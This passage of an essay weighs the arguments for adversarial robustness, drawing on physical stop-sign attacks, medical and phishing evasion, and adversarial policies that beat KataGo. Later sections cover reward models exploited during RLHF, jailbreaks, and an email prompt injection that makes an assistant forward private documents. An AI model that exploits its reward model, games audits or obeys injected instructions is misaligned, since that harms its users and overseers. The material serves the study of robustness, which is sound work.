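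The transfer results are much less encouraging. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares the original CLIP with six versions adversarially trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. Clean zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.08% to between 64.64% and 78.46% on CIFAR-10, and from 57.16% to between 35.94% and 47.38% on CIFAR-100. Salman and colleagues found their largest gains on these two datasets. The tests differ, because they trained a new final layer on each dataset and used adversarial training from the start. Even so, a short period of adversarial training doesn't improve CLIP's features for general use.

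The narrow training data may largely explain this. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), one CLIP model learned from another that had been adversarially trained on Tiny ImageNet. The student model improved on Tiny ImageNet but became much worse on several other datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used captioned web images instead and achieved more robustness than earlier methods. The same kind of training on ImageNet brought no such improvement. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining and claims that the resulting model keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability. That would remove a cost of robustness, but Salman and colleagues made the stronger claim that robust features transfer better.

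### Other ways to get the same features

Each attack step in adversarial training requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with the seven steps that Engstrom and colleagues used, an update takes about eight times as much compute as in ordinary training. If a method that needs less compute gives the same features, there is no longer a case for using adversarial training to learn them.

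There are probably ways to get readable gradients with less computation than adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues also got them by penalizing the size of the gradient and by randomized smoothing, the noise-based certification method. Neither method requires a search for attacks, so training should take less computation, although smoothing makes each answer slower. But both methods also make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and others in which training a network to have readable gradients made it more robust. If readable gradients and robustness come together whatever the method, we could replace adversarial training with a method that takes less computation and still get a robust network. But robustness might then be only a by-product of the features we want.

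Moderate robustness also seems to be enough. Readability peaked at moderate robustness in experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, and *MAGIC* (2022) generated pictures with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which was trained with a low perturbation budget and kept high accuracy. Anyone who wants robustness only for its features therefore has a reason to stop well below the level that might be needed to defend against determined attackers.

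Some other approaches have done less well. Training on pictures repainted in various artistic styles discourages reliance on texture, but Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset they compared. Training without labels doesn't produce robust features by itself. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), MoCoV3, a model trained this way, held up better than others, but its performance on ImageNet still dropped by 54% under the more damaging of two attacks. Ordinary training on the pictures that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt does give fairly robust features, but rebuilding the pictures requires a network that is already robust.

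Pretraining on a huge and varied dataset is another way to get features that transfer well. *Diversifying Counterattacks* reports that the original CLIP correctly classified 96.41% of the pictures in STL-10, another standard dataset, without having trained on it, but its robust accuracy there was 0.04%. Pretraining on that scale is expensive, but the models already exist and many people can reuse them. Features can therefore be very useful for new tasks without being robust, and someone who only wants good transfer has little reason to train for robustness.

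## The case from security and safety-critical applications

The most familiar reason for robustness is security. Machine-learning models now help steer cars, read medical scans, recognize faces at checkpoints and catch malware. Somebody could gain from fooling each of these systems, and researchers have shown many ways to do it, so the models ought to be robust. On this argument, robustness is valuable only as a means, and its value depends on who the attackers are, what they can change, and whether they have an easier way to get what they want.

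### Road signs

The standard example comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their attacker can't get into the car's computer but can change what its camera sees. This is harder than altering a digital picture. The camera sees the sign from many distances and angles, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the attacker can't touch the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single change δ that would work in many photographs of the sign:

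$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + N(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

M is a mask that confines the change to graffiti-like patches on the sign, and N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The pictures xᵢ show the sign under different conditions, some real and some simulated, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match each picture. J is the loss for the label y* that the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The stickers worked in every photograph from the lab tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

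However, the researchers had built the classifier themselves, knew its internal workings and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign in the scene, using a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) questioned whether the attack would work on detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues later extended it to the YOLO detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system in real driving conditions.

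Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They drove four recent car models across the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, and tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers against models that the attacker couldn't inspect.

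Part of the reason may be that cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four models still reacted to the sign when they reached the place where it had been. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it only has to succeed once. If an attack has probability p of working at each of n independent moments, the chances of success are

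$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has only a 35% chance of working at all ten, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each has a 65% chance of working at least once. Successive views of a sign are not really independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference. Memory can't explain all the results, either. Of the two cars that could recognize stop signs, the attacks fooled the one that had this memory but not the one that lacked it.

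The rest of a driving system can also compensate for a vision model's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a vision model miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. It also cites an attack that did affect a whole system, in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

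All of these were researchers' own tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that a real attacker would go to so much trouble. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers already have to build cars that stay safe when sign detection fails. But making cars miss signs wouldn't achieve every attacker's goal. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies an attacker who wants to divert a self-driving car to a chosen destination, and tests the idea in simulation and on a small model car.

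### Medical images and billing

Attackers have a clearer motive in medicine, where they can profit from fraud. American dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, and Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, mention one in Florida who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by requiring an algorithm to confirm each diagnosis from a photograph before the insurer pays, but a dishonest doctor could then alter the photograph. Insurers might also have reason to cheat if an algorithm's diagnosis obliged them to pay for eye surgery. A drug company could alter the scans used to measure tumours in a clinical trial.

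The researchers trained three classifiers on public data, using the same common network design for each, and attacked them with projected gradient descent. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible but work on any picture, so an attacker could attach one to a camera lens. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary medical images that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

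| Pictures | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, made on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, made on a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The doctor has a good reason to keep the changes small. Sending in a photograph of someone else's melanoma would be easier, but retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether the picture came from another patient. A tiny change preserves the features that identify the patient. If the doctor alters only borderline cases, a human reviewer who disagrees with the algorithm may see this as a difference of opinion, because specialists often disagree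 about such images.

The story is weak because it depends on a rule that Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to adopt, and fraudsters have simpler methods. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a clinic that billed a visit for a tetanus booster as a fuller consultation, with a diagnosis of back pain that the patient denied having. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* reports that machine learning now helps to screen claims for fraud, but these systems compare billing codes with medical records, so a fraudster would have more reason to alter the codes or records than images. Finlayson and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested that "upcoding", in which providers look for the combination of codes that pays most, is arguably already an adversarial attack.

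Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, brought the warning to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. They add that swapping a few words for carefully chosen synonyms could fool a hypothetical algorithm that judges a patient's opioid risk. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, acknowledged in its announcement of the article that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

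Slee (2019) raised a different objection in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, that these attacks look much like the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes. If an algorithm wrongly rejects an operation that a patient needs, for example, a doctor might adjust the input until the algorithm approves it. Making the algorithm more robust would make such mistakes harder to correct.

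### Face recognition

At a checkpoint, an attacker may want to pass for someone who is allowed in, or to avoid being recognized as someone who isn't. The best-known attack of the first kind fooled face-recognition systems using glasses with a printed pattern on the frames, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that pose, distance and lighting changed little. Gilmer and colleagues think that if a human guard is present, an impostor would choose a good prosthetic mask instead. The glasses fool only the computer, so a guard who compares the wearer with the photograph on the screen will see two different people.

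A person on a list of banned visitors has more freedom. The guards don't know what the person normally looks like, so the disguise can be as different from the original face as the visitor likes, provided it looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. A thief with a stolen phone doesn't have to look natural, because nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone X's face recognition, but this too was a demonstration and not a theft.

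### Malware, phishing and content filters

Security systems face real attackers, such as the spammers and malware authors who have been evading automatic filters for decades. They can change almost anything as long as the advertisement remains readable or the program still does its damage. Some malware encrypts its harmful part and varies the code that unlocks it, so that each copy looks different. Gilmer and colleagues found two defences designed to protect malware detectors against a limited number of changes to a known malicious file, but they consider it implausible that malware authors would keep to such a limit. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the video or filming a television screen, changes that their viewers notice but don't mind.

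Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. A security company gave them access to the logs of a commercial detector that examines the appearance of web pages. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

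The most common tricks on these 100 pages were writing the company's name in a different style (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Others left out the company's name or stretched its logo. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image, and none of them requires any knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients. The sample may also have missed the best attacks, because it contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, and a good adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was safe.

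Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, first planned to build a copy of the detectors' model, a standard research technique, but this required too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web code instead. They sent 320 queries over 42 days, whereas one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which in this case would be misleading about which attack took more work.

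On a large platform, the attacker may not even reach the model. Facebook first checks whether a script is posting the material, then whether the account is genuine, then whether it behaves like a spammer's, and only then uses a model to examine the content. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which check caught it, so it's hard to improve the attack by trial and error.

Security companies have to decide which attacks to spend money on. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers are probably too low, because victims may not recognize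 or report such attacks. They also date from August 2022, and Zhang and colleagues' attacks on commercial AI assistants show that altered pictures now work against widely used products. Still, the numbers suggest that criminals had little need for the methods researchers were studying. Of the 88 papers on the subject at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

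### Defences against small changes

Gilmer and colleagues used cases like these to compare the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences with what real attackers can do. Under those rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it by at most ε. The illegal streamer has to preserve the content of a particular video but can otherwise change it freely. A banned visitor can present any face that looks natural, a malware author can write any program that does the damage, and the phone thief has no such limits. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker whose changes had to be impossible to notice. Finlayson and colleagues' dishonest doctor comes close, since the picture has to pass as the patient's own, but even this doctor could make a visible change if it looked like a camera fault.

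Limits on ℓp distance don't capture invisibility very well either. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but the ℓp distance between the two versions is usually large. A defence can therefore withstand every change within its stated limit and still be vulnerable to many others that are hard to notice.

To show how little protection this may give, Gilmer and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had built and nobody had broken under the usual rules. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes of the digit, so that anyone could still read it, and the network got every digit wrong. They also drew a straight line across each picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network, and half of the time they found an error within about six tries.

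### The test-set attack

An attacker may not need to alter an input to fool a model. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. People did more or less this to Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures. They posted on Twitter the pictures it got wrong, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

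An attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a share e of them, this takes 1/e attempts on average. Adversarial training usually raises e. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network got 4.8% of unaltered pictures wrong after ordinary training and 12.7% wrong after adversarial training, which cuts the average number of attempts from about 21 to about eight. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises ordinary error, unless its designers can say why their attackers wouldn't use this method.

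Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate subsection. In his view, the number of errors matters most when nobody is attacking. For security, it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, whether they work every time and whether other models share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that produces one altered picture from each original. These pictures occupy no volume in the space of possible inputs, so measuring errors by volume misses them. But most undefended models get them wrong, and an attacker can produce them directly. He thought designers should choose between ordinary accuracy and robustness by estimating the conditions a system will face, including how often someone will attack it.

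Which of these arguments applies depends on what the attacker needs. The test-set attack suits someone who can make many attempts and profit from any error, and limiting the number of attempts makes it much harder. The dishonest dermatologist needs a particular answer about a particular patient, so a predictable method is more useful to him than random mistakes. Still, he might succeed by photographing the same mole repeatedly until the algorithm gave the answer he wanted. Robust training could make this easier too, because it would probably increase the number of borderline moles that the algorithm gets wrong. Finlayson and colleagues also recognized an ethical problem, since the extra wrong diagnoses would harm patients of honest doctors as well.

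### Robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for using a model safely where security matters, though they accept that attackers don't limit themselves to small changes. An attacker who can make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make tiny ones, so a model that fails on tiny changes can't be secure against this attacker.

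The reply works when the attacker controls the digital file, as a spammer or a dishonest doctor does. It works less well for road signs. Someone with stickers can't alter the sky behind the sign, so a car could in principle withstand every possible sticker and still fail under a tiny change to the whole picture. Resisting the attacks people can really make wouldn't then require robustness to that change. Even where such robustness is necessary, it may not be enough to stop attackers. Phishers who can get past a detector by blurring a logo can still do so if the detector is robust only to invisible changes.

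Mangal and colleagues also argue that work on small changes helps with larger ones. A rotation, for example, can be described by a single number, the angle, so researchers can adapt the same methods to cover every angle up to some limit. They also cite studies in which training against small changes improved robustness to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that this robustness doesn't transfer, and their attack on the background of handwritten digits supports that view. The methods seem to transfer to other kinds of change more readily than any one model's robustness does.

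### Proving that a whole vehicle is safe

The last argument from Mangal and colleagues concerns safety and doesn't require an attacker. Cars and aircraft may use a vision model as one part of a larger system, and engineers would like to prove that the whole system is safe. For example, a model on a taxiing aircraft might use camera images to estimate how far the aircraft has drifted from the centre of the taxiway, so that a controller can steer it back. A proof that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway has to assume something about how often the model is wrong, and a more accurate model can support a stronger guarantee.

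In research on such systems, more accurate vision models led to stronger safety guarantees, and models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. Mangal and colleagues infer from this that better robustness could make the whole system safer.

This doesn't quite follow, because the second observation compares different inputs to the same model. It doesn't show that making a model more robust makes it more accurate overall, and adversarial training often makes it less accurate. But the observation could still be useful. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run a certifier on each input and give no answer if the check fails. If a model is more accurate on the inputs that pass, the aircraft could rely on those readings and slow down or request help when the model gives no answer. The guarantee would improve even if the model's overall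 accuracy stayed the same, as long as the checks were fast enough and most inputs passed.

An attacker could also undermine a safety proof that relies on ordinary error rates. Suppose that a model misreads 1% of camera frames, that the errors are independent, and that the vehicle is in danger only after five misreadings in a row. The chance that any given five frames are all wrong is one in ten billion. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign fooled the classifier in more than four-fifths of the frames from a moving car, and at that rate five errors in a row would be common. This partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' point that designers must already allow for mistakes, because a car that copes with rare, independent errors may not cope when an attacker causes the same error repeatedly.

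## The case from the safety of advanced AI systems

In the security cases, the attacker is a person outside the system. FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that AI models will also have to withstand other AI models, including ones they help train. Its concern is *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended.

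### Helper models

Most alignment methods involve at least two models, a main system that will act in the world and a helper that trains or checks it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people judge a sample of answers, and a helper called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the main system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score answers faster and more cheaply than people.

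Suppose that the reward model gives an answer y the score r(y) + e(y), where r(y) is the score the answer deserves and e(y) is the reward model's error. If π stands for the main system, training tries to find

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(y) + e(y)\,\big].$$

Training uses only the reward model's score, so an answer that the reward model badly overrates counts for as much as a good one. If overrated answers are easier to find than good ones, the main system will learn to give those. Training then searches for the reward model's errors much as an attacker searches for an image classifier's, though nobody intends it to. The main system keeps what it has learned after training ends, so the damage lasts. FAR AI notes that reward models for language still give high scores to some gibberish. People can be fooled too. In one case, a system learned to look as if it was grasping an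 object when it wasn't.

How likely this is depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether anything pushes it to do so. FAR AI rated five kinds of method on both counts.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
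| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, for instance by having models debate each other. The incentive to inflate the score is high in the first two rows because the main system trains directly on the helper's verdicts. Imitation learning only copies human demonstrations, so there is no score to inflate, but it can't take a system much beyond human ability.

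Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. An imitation-trained model sends parts of a hard question to copies of itself, and a new model is then trained on the combined answers. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. But it also has detailed information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer can spoil every answer that depends on it.

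Even auditing tools, which look safest because they don't supply a training signal, can become less reliable with repeated use. A company that has spent heavily on a system will probably change the training and try again after a failed check rather than scrap the system. Each new attempt is another chance to produce a system that passes without being safe.

The ratings are FAR AI's judgments, not measurements. The argument behind them also depends on the premise that helpers will still be fragile when the systems they train are powerful.

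### A forecast from 2023

FAR AI counted robustness as "solved" if nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since an attacker could still trick a system into giving away 10% more than it should in every trade. In March 2023, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These figures imply an 80% chance that developers would have to align the first transformative systems using exploitable helpers.

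The 20% covers the possibility of a sudden insight, or of robustness improving along with general ability. The 45% is based on the expectation that money would go into the problem once much of the economy relied on AI, and that AI systems would do some of the research. FAR AI compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers broke one cipher after another for decades. The standard cipher of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears to be secure. The 35% is based on the fact that progress in machine learning also helps attackers. Human intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation, for example by some cults.

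### The Go experiments

Many people in AI safety had assumed that fragility would disappear as systems became more capable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

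The researchers trained an adversary that could only make legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often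 until the move before. This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then used that strategy without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. A program can therefore be far better than any human on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

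KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions that showed the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, to see whether KataGo's network type caused the weakness. The table shows how new ring attacks did against each program.

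| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks differed from the old one in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People can handle all the variants about equally easily, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, though only when KataGo searched much less.

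The defences did help. Making a program resist any one known attack took little computing power, and new attacks became harder to find. Against the program that had trained for nine rounds, one new adversary needed less than 5% of the program's computing power to win 81% of games when the program was set to search little, but it won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much.

Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because there are few legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and resisting an opponent is the point of the game. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The results show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but we can't infer from them how fragile a future reward model will be.

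### Objections to the helper argument

A reward model doesn't have to score every possible answer correctly. It only needs to be right about the answers that the main system currently gives. When the system starts to exploit an error, people can notice the bad answers, label them and retrain the reward model. On this view, a fragile helper makes training more expensive because it needs more human labels, but it doesn't ruin the result. Developers can also stop the main system from wandering too far by subtracting a penalty from its score:

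$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(y) + e(y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the system before this stage of training, and D measures how much its answers have changed since then. A large β keeps the system away from strange answers that were not in the reward model's training data, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

FAR AI replies that the main system may find new errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well. The Go experiments partly support this reply, since each correction stopped the known attack but not close variants of it. If reward models behave the same way, people might need to label almost every exploit separately, and the reward model would save them little work. But the Go adversaries had no limit on how strangely they could play, and the penalty is meant to impose such a limit.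 The objection therefore seems strong for systems that stay close to human ability, but weaker for systems that must go far beyond it, because these need more training against the helper and people are less able to spot their mistakes.

Some errors also matter much less than others. FAR AI imagines a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing and, because of stickers on road signs, 3 for driving round the block. A car trained on these scores would annoy its passengers but wouldn't hurt them. So a helper may only need to be reliable about catastrophes.

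FAR AI agrees that an aligned but easily exploited main system needn't be dangerous, especially if it can find and repair its own weaknesses. The organization worries more about helper systems that lack robustness, since they can produce a misaligned system. Still, a powerful and well-meaning system would be an attractive target for hostile governments, and if misaligned systems already existed, an aligned but exploitable system might be unable to restrain them.

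FAR AI prefers another solution, alignment methods that still work when a helper fails. It compares this to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also limit what each program can do, so that a bug they missed causes less damage. Developers could prevent the main system from querying the tools that will audit it, or use several very different checks so that one of them is likely to catch a problem. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the improved helper. The helper would then only need to avoid being exploited twice in the same way.

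These methods have limits. Several checks may fail together because an attack that fools one model often fools others, and a helper that supplies the training signal can't be isolated from the system it trains. FAR AI favours these methods partly because few people were working on them, while years of research on robustness had produced modest results. Its argument therefore shows that robustness is a very desirable property for a helper, but not that it is the best research problem to work on.

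### Misuse and prompt injection

Misuse is another reason to make language models robust. Developers train models to refuse to help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons, but refusals give little protection if people can get around them with a jailbreak. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. But they think the worst case has barely improved, and that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

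The strength of this argument depends on what else the attacker could do. Robust refusals achieve little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, or if the developer has published the model's weights, because an attacker can then retrain the model to stop refusing. The argument is strongest for a model that offers dangerous help unavailable elsewhere and that people can use only through the developer's own service.

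In a prompt injection attack, the user is usually the victim. Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and send messages. A stranger could email that person hidden instructions, and an assistant that followed them might forward private documents. Any agent that reads web pages, files or messages from strangers faces this problem, and the possible damage grows with what the agent is allowed to do. Restricting its permissions would limit the damage even if the model remained easy to fool, but it would also make the agent less useful.

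### Whether larger models are more robust

Recent studies of language models suggest that robustness doesn't come with scale, so developers can't simply wait for it. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between a small model's size and the average success rate of attacks (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For two attacks written in meaningful language, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they understood the attacks better. However, models trained on more text resisted some simple attacks better.

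*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size didn't predict robustness in seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. These models are small by current standards, but frontier models don't improve steadily either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that robustness rose from one release to the next, then fell below its starting point after a minor update.

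*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. They learned more from each example in adversarial training, but they also needed more computing power to run, so they gained less robustness for a given amount of it. In every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The trends suggested, though, that adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage if models become large enough.

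*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a training method similar to the nine rounds in Go. One model learns to write prompt injections and another learns to resist them, each improving in response to the other. The defender's robustness rose fairly steadily on tests kept out of its training, which is encouraging. The Go programs, however, failed a harder test, in which researchers trained a new adversary against the finished program. A good score on a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks doesn't show that a model would pass that test.

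### Measuring robustness in language models

All of these comparisons depend on measurements that are much less reliable than those for images. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a general definition of what an evaluator wants to know:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \,\in\, C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

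C(x) is the set of changed inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how much the model's output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) contains every picture within the perturbation budget, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Jailbreaks have no perturbation budget, so C(x) has no clear boundary. A language model's output can be any length, and no formula for d can rank texts by how harmful they are.

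People and developers also differ on what counts as harmful. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may then reflect a difference in policy rather than an attack that overcame the model's training.

Even with an agreed goal, evaluators of language models lack a dependable attack. Standard attacks on images almost always defeat an undefended classifier, so a defence that survives them has had some effect. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence. With images, evaluators can also check a test by removing the limit on the attacker, who should then always succeed. If the attack still fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks may fail without a lot of human effort.

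Evaluators usually rely on another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can also be fooled. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than guessing. Rando and colleagues add that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A defence could also get a perfect score by running the same judge on its own answers and blocking any that the judge would count as a successful attack. The choice of judge can change the result of a comparison. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that the ranking of its seven models depended on how it measured success.

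Commercial models are also hard to evaluate because companies update them without saying what has changed. If an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter for that attack. Independent researchers exposed many weak image defences by retesting them, but retesting defences for large language models costs far more, so fewer people are likely to try.

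Schwinn and colleagues recommend simpler tests that don't need a judge. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a certain hidden phrase. They would know in advance that a successful attack exists, and anyone could check whether the key came out. But progress on such tests might not carry over to real attacks. People have got past the safeguards of leading models just by rewording a request, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Rando and colleagues see a place for both kinds of work, as long as researchers make clear in each paper whether they are studying a real threat or a simplified scientific problem.

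## The case that robustness is good only in systems that deserve protection

In most of the cases so far, the system was worth defending and the attacker was a thief, a fraudster or a spammer. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers systems that harm the people they make decisions about. A defence protects whoever runs the system. Police forces, employers and landlords usually don't ask people's permission before using face recognition on them, and opting out can be hard. When the paper was written, Clearview AI was collecting faces from public web pages, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company a picture of a government identity document. For people in this position, a weakness in the model may be one of the few means of resistance, and a better defence would remove it.

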